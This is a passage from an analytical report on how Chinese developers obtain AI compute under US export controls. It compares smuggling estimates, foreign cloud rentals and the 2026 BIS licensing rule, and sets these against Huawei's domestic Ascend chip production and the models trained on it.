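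ChinaTalk added its own simulated estimate for 2025, 312,000 H100e, to the CNAS median for 2024, for a total of 452,000. The table compares the medians in H100e. Medians from simulations don't add up exactly.

| Period | Earlier estimates | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 103,000 (CNAS) | 159,000 |
| 2025 | 312,000 (ChinaTalk) | 480,000 |
| Through 2025 | 452,000 (ChinaTalk) | 663,000 |

The CNAS figure here is lower than 140,000 because about a third of the chips in its model were older A100s, each counted as about a third of an H100. ChinaTalk counted every chip as a full H100, so its total is higher than the sum of the rows above it.

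Much of the disagreement is about which chips smugglers brought in. For 2025, Epoch AI's median is 30 percent higher than ChinaTalk's in number of chips but 54 percent higher in computing power, because Epoch AI assumes that about half of the smuggled chips were B200s or the newer B300s. The mix of chips also explains most of the growth in computing power that Epoch AI finds between 2024 and 2025, when the number of smuggled chips rose by about two thirds and their computing power tripled.

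The three estimates share sources and methods, so their agreement adds less support than it appears to. ChinaTalk uses the CNAS figure for 2024 and follows the CNAS model to estimate 2025. Epoch AI also took its ranges for sellers and sales volumes from CNAS. All three rely on the same few newspaper investigations, including one report of a $120 million order for 2,400 H100s. ChinaTalk and Epoch AI both adjusted their figures to the Supermicro charges. All three estimates are probably too high if the newspapers' sources exaggerated their business, and may be too low if reporters found only the sellers who were willing to advertise.

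Epoch AI's two methods overlap, with five of the smaller cases appearing on both the diversion and the resale side. The *Financial Times* reported that more than $1 billion worth of chips entered China between April and July 2025, many of them in Supermicro servers. Epoch AI acknowledges that some of these servers may be the ones prosecutors later described.

### Trade and procurement records

Researchers can use customs statistics to check for smuggling without relying on what smugglers tell reporters. When one country ships goods to another, both normally record the trade, so a large mismatch may be a sign of smuggling. Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, $3.2 billion more than the $0.6 billion of server exports to China that Malaysia recorded.

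Smuggling would produce such a gap if exporters hid the servers from Malaysian customs but importers declared them in China. The importers would have little reason to hide them, since China does not ban the sale of chips under American export controls. At the price per unit of computing power in the Supermicro case, $3.2 billion would buy about 180,000 H100e. Malaysia alone would then account for more than a quarter of Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling.

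However, the gap has other possible explanations. Countries usually record imports by where the goods were made and exports by where they are going next. If a company assembled a server in Malaysia and sold it through a distributor in Hong Kong, China could list it as a Malaysian import while Malaysia listed it as an export to Hong Kong. Exporters and importers may also classify the same machine differently, for instance as a server in one country and computer parts in the other. Differences in timing, shipping costs and declared prices also affect the figures, though they could hardly turn $0.6 billion into $3.8 billion. Some of the servers may also have contained no controlled chips, since Chinese companies could lawfully import Nvidia's H20s until April 2025.

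Also, smuggled servers that only pass through Malaysia should not appear as Malaysian goods if the Chinese importer correctly declares where they were made. Juniewicz describes the pattern as consistent with smuggling, and the evidence doesn't support a stronger claim. Checking when the gap opened and which companies received the goods could rule out some innocent explanations.

Records of individual shipments are more specific but cover very little. C4ADS used trade data to identify 50 shipments of controlled Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, sent through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. An earlier search by the investigative group AEOW/INPACT (2025) found six shipments of A100s and H100s worth $642,060.

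C4ADS also searched Chinese government records from July 2025 to January 2026, which are independent of American prosecutors and Southeast Asian customs officers. It found that universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 controlled chips worth $1.7 million, as part of much larger equipment contracts. Most of the buyers had ties to the Chinese government and defense industry.

At $25,000 per chip, the 50 shipments would amount to about 540 chips. Adding the universities' 56 brings the total to roughly a tenth of one percent of Epoch AI's median. C4ADS says that its findings almost certainly understate the problem, because it counted only chips that the documents mention by name. That must be right, but the size of the undercount is unknown because the records do not show what share of smuggled chips appears by name in paperwork. The records confirm that controlled chips reach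 Chinese institutions, including some with military ties, but they are of little use for estimating the total.

Malaysia has begun to stop some shipments itself. Since 2025 it has required a permit to export American AI chips. In June 2026 its customs service seized 72 servers worth 52.9 million ringgit, or about $13 million, at Kuala Lumpur's airport, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). The title gives the value in Singapore dollars. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports another seizure in October. The two seizures together are worth less than 1 percent of the trade gap for 2024 and 2025. Malaysia may be missing most of the traffic, or there may now be less of it to catch.

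### What smuggled chips can support

For frontier training, the number of chips in one place matters more than the national total. Known orders on the Chinese market are fairly small. One seller told the *New York Times* that companies ordered 200 to 300 chips at a time, and another described an order of 2,000. Among the smaller cases on Epoch AI's list, the largest involves about 10,000 chips, possibly split among several buyers.

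A cluster of 2,400 H100s running at 40 percent of its peak speed would need more than three years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the threshold that BIS used in 2025 for the most advanced models. But DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, one of the best open models of late 2024, on 2,048 H800s, which Chinese companies had been able to buy legally. A single known smuggling order could therefore supply enough chips to train a model like V3, though not one at today's frontier.

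The Supermicro allegations suggest that a larger cluster was possible. At the average price in that case, $510 million would buy about 16,000 chips, or 29,000 H100e. If one customer had put them all in one cluster, it could have reached 10²⁶ operations in about 100 days. Prosecutors describe several brokers with customers in China, so one buyer probably did not get all the chips, but there is no public record of how the servers were distributed.

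All the smuggled chips together would make a modest frontier site by American standards. Epoch AI's median estimate of their total compute is less than half of the 1.4 million H100e planned for SpaceX's Colossus 2. The upper end of Epoch's interval is slightly above 1.4 million, but the chips could match Colossus 2 only if they all still worked and were in the same place.

Smuggled chips are also harder to maintain. Chips and connections fail regularly in large clusters, and one failure can interrupt a training run on thousands of chips. Nvidia says it does not service or support diverted systems, according to BBC's *Trio charged over alleged plot to smuggle Nvidia chips*, so owners must find their own engineers and get spare parts from the same market as the chips. ChinaTalk therefore doubts that much of the smuggled compute is usable in large clusters, but adds that it is unclear how well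 engineers outside Nvidia can repair the hardware. China has many skilled engineers with years of experience with Nvidia's chips, so the lack of support seems more likely to raise costs than to make large clusters impossible.

Small lots of chips are easier to use for running finished models, fine-tuning them or doing research. Those uses still concern officials who worry mainly about military applications. The universities in the C4ADS study had only a few dozen chips between them, too few to train a model near the frontier, but such institutions may not need one for weapons research.

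None of the estimates shows what the buyers did with the chips. CNAS points out that, of 22 notable models developed solely in China by early 2025 with known training hardware, only two were trained on Chinese chips. This is good evidence that Chinese developers preferred foreign chips, but it does little to show that they trained on smuggled ones, because they had also legally bought hundreds of thousands of A100s, A800s and H800s.

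Prices might show how far smuggling offsets the controls. Epoch AI says smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. Buyers would not pay that if they could easily get the same chips legally, so the controls must have made computing in China more expensive. But CNAS cites a September 2024 *Financial Times* report that Nvidia's chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States. That is hard to reconcile with a severe shortage at the time, at least of the older chips and small servers that many cloud companies rent out.

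### Whether smuggling moves development

A Chinese developer that buys smuggled chips usually still trains its model in China, as it would have without the controls. The controls change how it gets the chips and what it pays for them. Smuggling is leakage in the sense used here, because development continues despite the controls, but it is not evidence that training moves to another jurisdiction.

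The controls do reduce how much American officials know about China's chips. Without the controls, Nvidia would sell openly to Chinese companies, keep records of its customers and help them maintain their clusters. ChinaTalk's estimates are much less precise for smuggled compute, where the top of the range is seven times the bottom, than for legally purchased compute, where it is about 1.4 times the bottom. With legal sales, American officials would know roughly who had the chips and how many, but they still could not inspect a laboratory in Beijing or stop a training run there, and China would have far more compute.

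The chips themselves move to a place with less American oversight, because once they are in China the US government can do little except punish the people who sent them. It might not have allowed the original sale if it had known the real buyer, so without smuggling, many of these chips might have stayed with the supplier or gone to a customer elsewhere.

Smuggling could change where training happens if it replaced renting, as in the location model. If cloud companies in Southeast Asia turn Chinese customers away because of the November 2026 rule and smuggled chips remain available, some training could return to China.

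## Rented chips: reports and estimates of remote use

By ChinaTalk's central estimate, Chinese companies get more than twice as much compute from chips they rent abroad as from smuggled chips. Renting was generally lawful until November 2026, so researchers can study contracts and named providers. But published bounds on total rented compute range from 670,000 to 9 million H100e, mainly because no cloud company had to disclose how much it rented to Chinese customers.

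### Why renting was lawful

BIS (2009) concluded that export controls did not cover computing capacity sold over a network, and BIS (2014) maintained that view in an opinion on cloud software that customers use without downloading it.

BIS could still have made exporters promise, as a condition of a chip license, that the buyer would not rent the chips to Chinese companies. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, says BIS historically did not use this power, probably because officials did not yet see remote access as an imminent threat.

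Some rentals did carry legal risk. BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign organizations that need a license for American technology, and a separate list of military end users. ByteDance is on neither, according to *ByteDance's $2.5 Billion Malaysia Play Exposes the Limits of AI Export Controls* (2026). According to the law firm summary *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule*, BIS's *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) also warned that a company might need a license to supply chips to a foreign cloud company if it knew that a model trained on them would serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A cloud company whose customer trains a model for banks has no obvious reason to suspect either use.

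The line between renting and buying was less clear than the 2009 and 2014 opinions suggest. Under BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), the license requirement covers chips that are "for" a company with a Chinese parent, wherever that company is. If a data center operator orders thousands of servers to fill one Chinese customer's contract, an official could argue that the chips are for the customer. But the same guidance allowed genuine data center operators who were otherwise following the rules to keep using and servicing the chips they had until further notice, so it gave them little reason to stop renting to existing customers.

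In January 2026, BIS (2026) began asking exporters about remote users, but only for licensed shipments to China of chips such as the H200. Exporters therefore had to tell American officials more about who would remotely use an H200 in Shanghai than about who was using a B200 in Johor, Malaysia.

### The documented cases

In June 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that engineers from a Chinese company had flown to Malaysia with hard drives in their luggage, in sets of 80 terabytes, and trained AI models there on about 300 rented servers with Nvidia chips. If each server had the usual eight chips, they used about 2,400. Press accounts differ on the total volume of data. Sending 80 terabytes over a one-gigabit line takes about a week, so the flights make most sense if the engineers had much more data than that, or if their employer wanted no record of a large transfer.

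In November 2025, the *Journal* reported a second case, which Tan summarizes. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, was using about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips (the generation that includes the B200) in an Indonesian data center to train models for finance and science. ChinaTalk treats this chip count as confirmed, which is rare for a rental.

These clusters are small, but they are better evidence than the large ones that the controls move development. A Shanghai company that builds models for finance and science has no obvious need for a data center near Indonesian customers. Few companies would fly hard drives to Malaysia if they could buy the same chips at home.

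ByteDance rents far more, and its motives are harder to tell apart. In a January 2025 discussion on ChinaTalk, the analyst Dylan Patel called it a top customer of Oracle, Google and several other clouds. In Malaysia it uses the Oracle cluster in Johor, which has no confirmed chip count, and since February 2025 it has leased H100 servers from Aolani Cloud. By March 2026 the two companies were also planning a Blackwell cluster. ByteDance's millions of users in the region could explain some of this capacity. But *ByteDance's $2.5 Billion Malaysia Play Exposes the Limits of AI Export Controls* describes the new cluster as meant for research and development, which ByteDance could do anywhere it had the chips.

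Tencent, the owner of WeChat, agreed to pay more than $1.2 billion to use 15,000 B200 chips near Osaka for three years, according to *Remote Access Security Act*, a blog post by the vendor Introl. Datasection, the Japanese company renting out the chips, also announced a cluster of 10,000 newer chips in Sydney. Japan and Australia were both among the eighteen trusted allies listed in the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule would have required Datasection, as a top-tier buyer, to promise not to rent a Chinese company enough compute to train a closed model with 10²⁶ operations. Tencent's chips could perform that many operations in about three months at 40 percent of their peak speed.

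The Osaka contract works out to about $80,000 per chip over three years, or $3 an hour. Smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the normal price. Megaspeed's imports cost about $34,000 per chip, so a smuggled chip would cost $51,000 to $68,000, before electricity, a building and repairs. Buying smuggled chips and renting therefore cost roughly the same, so a modest rise in rents could send some customers back to smugglers.

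Reports also cover public bodies, on a much smaller scale. Tan counts at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities that sought restricted American technology through cloud services in other countries. Seeking access is weaker evidence than using it, but Introl reports that at least one institution, Shenzhen University, spent about $28,000 on Amazon cloud servers with A100 and H100 chips. At $3 per chip-hour, that would rent one eight-chip server for about seven weeks.

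Some Chinese companies have rented chips inside the United States. TweakTown's *Loophole* relays a report by the news outlet The Information that ByteDance rented Nvidia chips there through Oracle, and that China Telecom, a state-owned phone company, had made similar arrangements with other cloud providers. The claim about China Telecom comes from two anonymous sources. Tan thinks such rentals probably continue but finds much less information about them than about those in Southeast Asia.

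### The cases against the new threshold

The November 2026 rule requires a license above 12 million TPP. The table compares the cases with that threshold, using 15,824 TPP for an H100 and 36,000 for a B200. Only the Tencent contract specifies the chip model, so the model in the other rows is a guess. The chip count for Aolani's planned cluster is also a guess, based on the assumptions that the project costs $2.5 billion, half of the money buys chips, and each chip costs $34,000.

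| Renter and place | Chips | Assumed model | TPP (millions) | Multiple of threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen University, Amazon cloud | 8 | H100 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Company with the hard drives, Malaysia | 2,400 | H100 | 38 | 3 |
| INF Tech, Indonesia | 2,300 | B200 | 83 | 7 |
| Tencent, Japan | 15,000 | B200 | 540 | 45 |
| ByteDance through Aolani, Malaysia (planned) | 37,000 | B200 | 1,330 | 111 |

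Only the company with the hard drives is close to the threshold. If its servers held A100s, which are rated at 4,992 TPP each, the total would be 11.98 million TPP and its landlord would need no license. The Tencent and INF Tech clusters are so far above the threshold that no plausible error about the chips would change the result, and their landlords will need licenses to continue after mid-February 2027 unless an exemption applies. ByteDance has the best claim to an exemption, because TikTok uses recommender systems to choose what its users see. Its landlords would have to establish how much of the cluster is used for recommendations and how much for training language models.

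The rule does not restrict rentals like Shenzhen University's. A state-linked laboratory could rent 700 H100s, or about 11 million TPP, and stay just under the threshold. Only the older rules on end use and listed entities could block such a rental, and they depend on the provider knowing who the customer is and what it is doing.

### Estimates of the total

ChinaTalk bases its estimate of 1.03 million H100e on the clusters that Chinese companies are known or believed to use. It gives each cluster a range of possible sizes, including a wide one for Oracle's site in Johor, a narrow one for INF Tech, and others for projects by Tencent and Alibaba in Southeast Asia. It draws further ranges for data centers in America, Europe and the rest of Asia from tender documents and press reports. The simulation then multiplies the result to allow for undiscovered rentals, which gives an interval of 600,000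 to 1.8 million.

The four cases with a known or guessable number of chips would make up only about an eighth of the central estimate. The hard-drive company, INF Tech and Tencent together account for about 42,000 H100e, and Aolani's planned cluster might add 84,000. The rest of the estimate comes from Oracle's cluster, the less certain projects, and the multiplier for what is missing.

King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, works from both ends. The lower bound, 670,000 H100e, adds up what journalists have reported that Chinese companies rent. The upper bound starts with all the AI chips sold and takes away those that nobody could rent:

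| Step | H100e left |
|---|---|
| AI chips sold from 2022 through 2025 | 20 million |
| Without sales to China and to companies that offer no cloud services | 16 million |
| Without compute set aside for American frontier developers | 11 million |
| Available for commercial rent | 9 million |

The last figure is the size of the rental market, so Chinese companies would reach it only if they rented all the capacity that cloud companies worldwide provide outside the frontier labs' contracts. At the price Tencent pays, that would cost more than $100 billion a year. Renting ChinaTalk's million H100e would cost about $12 billion, which is still a large sum but much more plausible. King's lower bound corresponds to a Chinese share of 7 percent of the market, and ChinaTalk's estimate corresponds to 11 percent.

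King also thinks the true figure is probably near 670,000, if the press reports are accurate. But some of the reported capacity in Malaysia is still planned, so the amount in use could be below the lower bound. It could also be well above that bound if smaller cloud companies have many Chinese customers that reporters have missed. ChinaTalk's author had heard many stories of Chinese companies pressing such firms for access, but could not find out how many of the firms had agreed.

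Both estimates rely on the same press coverage of a few large projects, so their similarity is unsurprising. ChinaTalk's demand-side article offers a more independent check. Subtracting the compute China has at home from the article's total of about 2.8 million H100e leaves roughly a million for renting. But the remainder depends on how many chips were smuggled in, and it falls below 100,000 if the highest figure in ChinaTalk's smuggling range is used. ChinaTalk also acknowledges that the demand figures involve more guesswork than the supply figures.

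How much renting adds to China's own compute depends on whether smuggled chips are counted as part of it. King writes that a million rented H100e would raise the total by at least 80 percent. With ChinaTalk's figures, the increase is 56 percent. King's base is at most about 1.3 million H100e, which suggests that it leaves out smuggled chips, and that would explain the whole gap.

Better records would improve estimates of remote use more than better methods would. ChinaTalk asked all four major American cloud companies what share of their compute serves companies headquartered in China, and none would answer. As far as King knows, cloud companies that track the figure do not share it with the US government either. When BIS announced the November 2026 rule, it gave no figure for the compute that restricted users obtain remotely, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing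 Abroad* (2026) notes. The license applications due by February 2027 should give officials their first systematic count, at least for the providers that apply.

### Whether offshore chips can train models

ChinaTalk's doubts about training on rented chips rest on latency. A signal in optical fiber takes at least 45 milliseconds to travel from Beijing to Johor and back. That delay would severely slow a training run split between the two places, but engineers in Beijing would barely notice it if they were running a cluster located wholly in Johor.

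Moving the data takes longer, but a developer has to do it only once per dataset and can fly it over on hard drives, as the engineers did. The finished model is much easier to move. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills one terabyte, which the same one-gigabit line could carry to China in a little over two hours.

Chinese limits on sending data abroad are a more serious obstacle, though they should affect some stages of development more than others. Developers first train a language model on huge amounts of text, much of it from the public web, where they can collect it as easily outside China as inside. Records of how Chinese users talk to a chatbot are more sensitive. A developer could do the first stage in Malaysia, then refine the model in China on the users' data. A company serving Chinese customers from Johor would find the limits harder to avoid, since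 every question a customer typed would leave the country. Offshore chips may therefore be better suited to training than to serving the home market.

Reports of actual use suggest the same. According to Tan, Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. If so, the leading Chinese developers can train advanced models remotely despite network delays. The evidence is still press reporting, and the length of the training runs and the number of chips used are not public.

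Size limits what smaller renters can do. Tan says INF Tech's 2,300 chips could fine-tune a frontier model but fall orders of magnitude short of what training a new one takes. This is true of today's frontier, since SpaceX's Colossus 2 is meant to have more than 250 times as much computing power as INF Tech's cluster. Size is less of a barrier to training models just behind the frontier, because INF Tech's cluster has about two and a half times the computing power of the 2,048 chips on which DeepSeek trained V3.

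### Rent or ban

People who wanted to end the rentals argued that if the United States refuses to sell a chip to a Chinese company, it makes little sense to let that company use the same chip over a network. Mike Lawler, the congressman who sponsored a bill to control remote access, called cloud rentals the "weakest link" in the export controls. When BIS issued its rule, the chairman of the House committee on China welcomed the end of loopholes that China had been "exploiting for years" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026).

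The limits on Chinese companies' access to chips before the rule support this view. The companies could not buy Blackwell chips, and H200 licenses were reportedly capped at 75,000 chips per customer, according to King. Nothing limited how many Blackwells they could rent. Tan adds that this weakened Washington's negotiating position, because permission to import H200s is worth less to Beijing when Chinese companies can already use better chips in Malaysia.

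Defenders of renting reply that a rented chip stays where American authorities can learn about its use and, if necessary, cut it off. American surveillance law lets the government collect information from US cloud companies about foreigners abroad. Cloud companies generally say that they do not watch what their customers compute, but they have the technical means to do so. If Chinese AI became more threatening, Washington could end the rentals quickly, whereas it cannot recall a chip already shipped to China. Tan notes that this threat works only once, so carrying it out early would give up leverage for a small gain.

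How much an American official could learn depends more on which company rents out the chips than on which country they are in. Oracle is an American company, so surveillance law gives the government a route to its records on ByteDance even though the cluster is in Malaysia. Datasection is Japanese, so the official might have to ask the Japanese government for information about Tencent. Outside researchers could not estimate the total to within a factor of ten, which suggests that few people were using whatever information the rentals made available. Intelligence agencies may know more than they publish, but an export control office that had to write a rule without giving a figure was probably not well informed.

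Cutting customers off can stop their next training run, but the models from earlier runs are already in China. Renting therefore gives Washington more control than selling chips or losing them to smugglers would, but less than effectively denying Chinese developers access. Whether to allow rentals depends on what those developers would do instead. If most of them would go without, the rentals undid much of the controls' effect. If they would buy smuggled or Chinese chips, ending the rentals would also reduce what American officials can see of their activity.

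Opponents of a ban also had practical objections. Checking customers costs cloud companies money, and some foreign ones might switch to Chinese chips to avoid the checks, although China has few to export for now. Host countries would resent American rules about who may use data centers on their soil. China could also retaliate. In 2025, after Washington extended its controls to companies with majority Chinese owners, Beijing restricted exports of rare earths, though American tariffs also played a part. China makes 93 percent of the world's magnets, which American arms manufacturers need.

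In November 2026, BIS chose to require licenses above a threshold instead of imposing a ban. The rule covers only foreign data centers, whereas Lawler's bill, which the House passed in revised form before May 2026, would also give BIS power over American ones. Tan warned that controlling only foreign sites would encourage Chinese companies to rent in the United States instead. American officials can see the work best there, which Tan suspects is why Chinese companies have so far preferred data centers in other countries.

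## Production data: chips made outside the controls

American officials can require a license for a rented cluster in Malaysia and prosecute smugglers, but they have much less power over chips that Chinese companies make and use in China. If the controls move Chinese developers onto such chips permanently, American officials can neither monitor that compute nor threaten to cut it off. So far the supply of these chips is small, and it depends on foreign parts more than the term "Chinese-made" suggests.

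### How China makes an AI chip

Huawei designs the Ascend, China's leading AI chip. SMIC, the country's largest chip manufacturer, prints the circuits onto silicon wafers and cuts the wafers into pieces called dies. A memory maker supplies the fast memory that feeds data to the dies, and a packaging company mounts the dies and memory together. A shortage at any step limits the number of finished chips.

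China cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print chip patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, and its own versions are still in development. SMIC therefore uses older machines and exposes the same layer several times to get fine lines, which is slow and expensive. Epoch AI puts SMIC's best process in mass production at 113 million transistors per square millimeter, about half the density that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC achieves for Nvidia's newest chips.

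Yield is the share of dies that work. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) cites reported yields below 50 percent at SMIC, compared with 90 percent at TSMC. Defects fall roughly at random, so a larger die is more likely to contain one. Epoch AI calculates that if 70 percent of 137-square-millimeter phone chips work, 12 percent of 800-square-millimeter dies will. At the same defect rate, shrinking a die from 665 to 400 square millimeters would raise the yield from about 18 to 35 percent.

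Huawei made roughly that change between its 2025 chip, the Ascend 910C, and its 2026 chip, the Ascend 950. Both chips contain two dies, but the 950's are smaller. This lowers performance from about 0.76 H100e for the 910C to about 0.5 for the 950.

The tightest current bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory dies and sits beside the main processor. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks from abroad in late 2024, before American controls on HBM took effect. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share in 2026. Huawei would then depend on smuggled memory and on Chinese suppliers, mainly CXMT, which has only begun to make HBM in quantity.

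### How much Huawei produces

ChinaTalk counts about 2.4 million Chinese-made chips, equivalent to 904,000 H100e, so the average chip has little more than a third of an H100's computing power. Alibaba's 470,000 chips are the largest group after Huawei's 1.25 million Ascends, but they amount to only about 70,000 H100e.

Production is growing fast. Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026 alone, with the combined computing power of 880,000 H100s. That is nearly as much as ChinaTalk's total for all Chinese makers to date. Nvidia should produce the equivalent of about 23 million H100s in the same year, so Huawei's output would be just under 4 percent of Nvidia's.

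Epoch AI based its estimate on how many chips each source of memory could support. The last column converts the units to H100e using the ratios above, so its total differs slightly from 880,000.

| Chip in 2026 | Memory | Units | H100e (about) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 330,000 |
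| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

More than two fifths of the compute Huawei makes in 2026 therefore needs foreign memory. The smuggling figure is speculative because Epoch AI infers it from unusual jumps in the revenue of two memory distributors.

Many of the processors were foreign too. A teardown of the 910C found dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea. According to Blablová and Rahman, TSMC made an estimated 2 million or more Ascend dies for Huawei's shell companies after the controls took effect. That would be enough for about a million 910Cs, before packaging losses, and ChinaTalk counts only 650,000. Much of the "domestic" supply so far is better described as smuggling at an earlier stage of production, which American enforcement can reach.

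Epoch AI also estimates that Huawei's output could be only about 1 percent of Nvidia's in 2028 if it used only Chinese HBM. This estimate leaves out smuggled HBM and chips with slower memory, such as the 950PR, so it isn't comparable with the 4 percent figure for 2026. On the same basis, Huawei's share would double from about half a percent in 2026, and its output would reach almost a million H100e a year in 2028. Huawei's published plans don't include more chips with slower memory, but it could change those plans if HBM stayed scarce.

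Chinese memory production should keep growing after that. Under optimistic assumptions, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030. Nvidia would still make several times as much, but Huawei's output would be very large by today's standards, and it would use Chinese memory. That supply might not keep Chinese developers at the frontier, but it could be enough to reproduce existing capabilities.

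Nvidia's output is so much larger than Huawei's that, for now, smuggled or rented American chips matter more than Chinese production. If Chinese developers smuggled or rented 4 percent of Nvidia's 2026 output, they would gain as much compute as from all of Huawei's chips that year.

### Huawei and Nvidia in the Chinese market

ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026) reported in June that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia in lawful sales of AI chips in China. Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, later said the same, citing Huawei's own data, but *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, notes that he did not disclose Huawei's share or the method used.

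Nvidia's accounts support his claim. Huxiu reports that licensed H200 sales to China brought in less than 1 percent of Nvidia's $89 billion data center revenue in the quarter to late July 2026. At $25,000 per chip, that is fewer than 36,000 chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produces the equivalent of about 220,000 H100s per quarter on average in 2026.

By ChinaTalk's tally, China already had 912,000 H100e of foreign chips, bought legally or smuggled, slightly more than the Chinese-made total. If rented chips are included, foreign technology supplied about two thirds of the compute that Chinese companies could use.

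### The Horinger data center

Production estimates rest on many assumptions about factories that outsiders cannot visit, while a large data center is easier to check. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to estimate the computing power of Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China.

AI chips give off a lot of heat, so the researchers identified the cooling units on each roof and calculated how much heat they could remove. They excluded one zone with too little cooling for AI servers. Blurred fan blades and a plume of water vapor suggested which of the remaining buildings were running. The researchers then assumed that those buildings were full of the chips Huawei was selling about four months before each one opened.

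Horinger is estimated to hold about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, or 81,000 H100 equivalents, with a 90 percent interval of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's record-holding Colossus 2. The chip mix is inferred, since a photograph of the roof can't show which chips are inside. But even the top of the interval is only about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity.

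Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the Horinger site will have 141,000 H100 equivalents by early 2028. Only two of the other Chinese sites that Cottier and Bye reviewed are likely to match or slightly exceed it today. China therefore seems to have no hidden domestic cluster comparable to the biggest American ones, though the researchers could have missed one.

Horinger could still perform 10²⁶ operations, the frontier threshold in the 2025 rule, in about seven weeks if Huawei could run all the operating buildings as one cluster at 30 percent of peak speed. Huawei may well not use the campus that way, because the campus appears to serve many different customers.

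### Which models Chinese chips have trained

Most leading Chinese developers train on Nvidia chips and use Chinese ones mainly to run the finished models. As of September 2026, The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) still described this as the usual practice at frontier labs such as DeepSeek.

| Model | Developer | Part played by Chinese chips |
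|---|---|---|
| Spark X1 (2025) | iFlytek | Reportedly all of the training |
| R2 (attempted) | DeepSeek | Failed training run, after which DeepSeek went back to Nvidia |
| V4 (April 2026) | DeepSeek | Running the model and reportedly some training |
| LongCat 2.0 (June 2026) | Meituan | All of the training, according to Meituan |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | Moonshot AI | None known in the main training run |

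Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* found no information on the hardware used for at least 40 percent of top models. Zhipu AI was the only notable lab to mention Huawei's chips in its training documents. Chinese developers may not disclose their use of smuggled or rented Nvidia chips, or of Huawei's Ascend chips, since American officials regard using Ascends as a possible breach of export rules.

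DeepSeek's V4 could be described as "trained on Huawei" chips even if those chips did only a small share of the computation. Most of the computation happens in pre-training, when a model learns from trillions of words. Later stages need less, and much of it goes to running the model to generate and score answers. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, argues that the 16,000 Huawei chips reportedly available to DeepSeek could handle many of these later stages and serve its customers. But there is no proof that DeepSeek used any of them for V4's pre-training.

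LongCat 2.0 is the best evidence that Chinese chips can handle a model's entire training run. Meituan, a food delivery company, says it trained the model on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. Cunningham checked whether this was plausible by estimating how many operations the training required. A common approximation is six times the number of parameters active for each token (a word or part of a word) times the number of tokens. With 48 billion active parameters and 35 trillion tokens, that gives about 10²⁵ operations, which 50,000 chips of the older Ascend 910B class could do in about 33 days.

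The claim is therefore credible, though Meituan has not published how long the run took or how much time was lost to failures. LongCat falls well short of the best models, and the run was only a tenth of the 2025 threshold.

Chinese chips are weakest at training. Cunningham estimates that one Nvidia GB300 matches three to five of Huawei's Ascends when running a model, but eight to ten when training one. The gap is narrower for running models because the Ascend lags less in memory speed than in arithmetic. Huawei's software is also less mature than Nvidia's. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek could not complete a training run for its R2 model, even after Huawei sent engineers to help.

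At quoted prices, Huawei's Ascend 950DT also costs more than a smuggled Nvidia B200 for the same computing power. Huxiu cites a Reuters report of quotes above 250,000 yuan (roughly $35,000) for the Ascend, or about $70,000 per H100e. A smuggled B200 sells for $51,000 to $68,000, or $20,000 to $27,000 per H100e. The quotes are not final prices, and the Ascend compares much better on memory speed. But a lab that wants to train a large model still has good reason to rent or smuggle Nvidia chips.

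DeepSeek's next large purchase fits this pattern. The Straits Times reports that the company plans to run its models on at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in a data center in Inner Mongolia. That is about 80,000 H100e, as much as Horinger has today, and half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. But if Chinese chips take over serving customers, DeepSeek can use more of its Nvidia chips for training.

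### Whether the controls created the supply

There is a case that the controls pushed China toward making its own chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says in *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026) that the company had about 95 percent of the Chinese market before the controls. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* argues that the controls are "inadvertently catalyzing" a more urgent and unified push for self-reliance. Shortages also give Chinese labs a reason to improve Huawei's software. In September 2026 DeepSeek published tools that let developers use much of the same code on Nvidia chips and Huawei's Ascend chips, which makes later switches easier.

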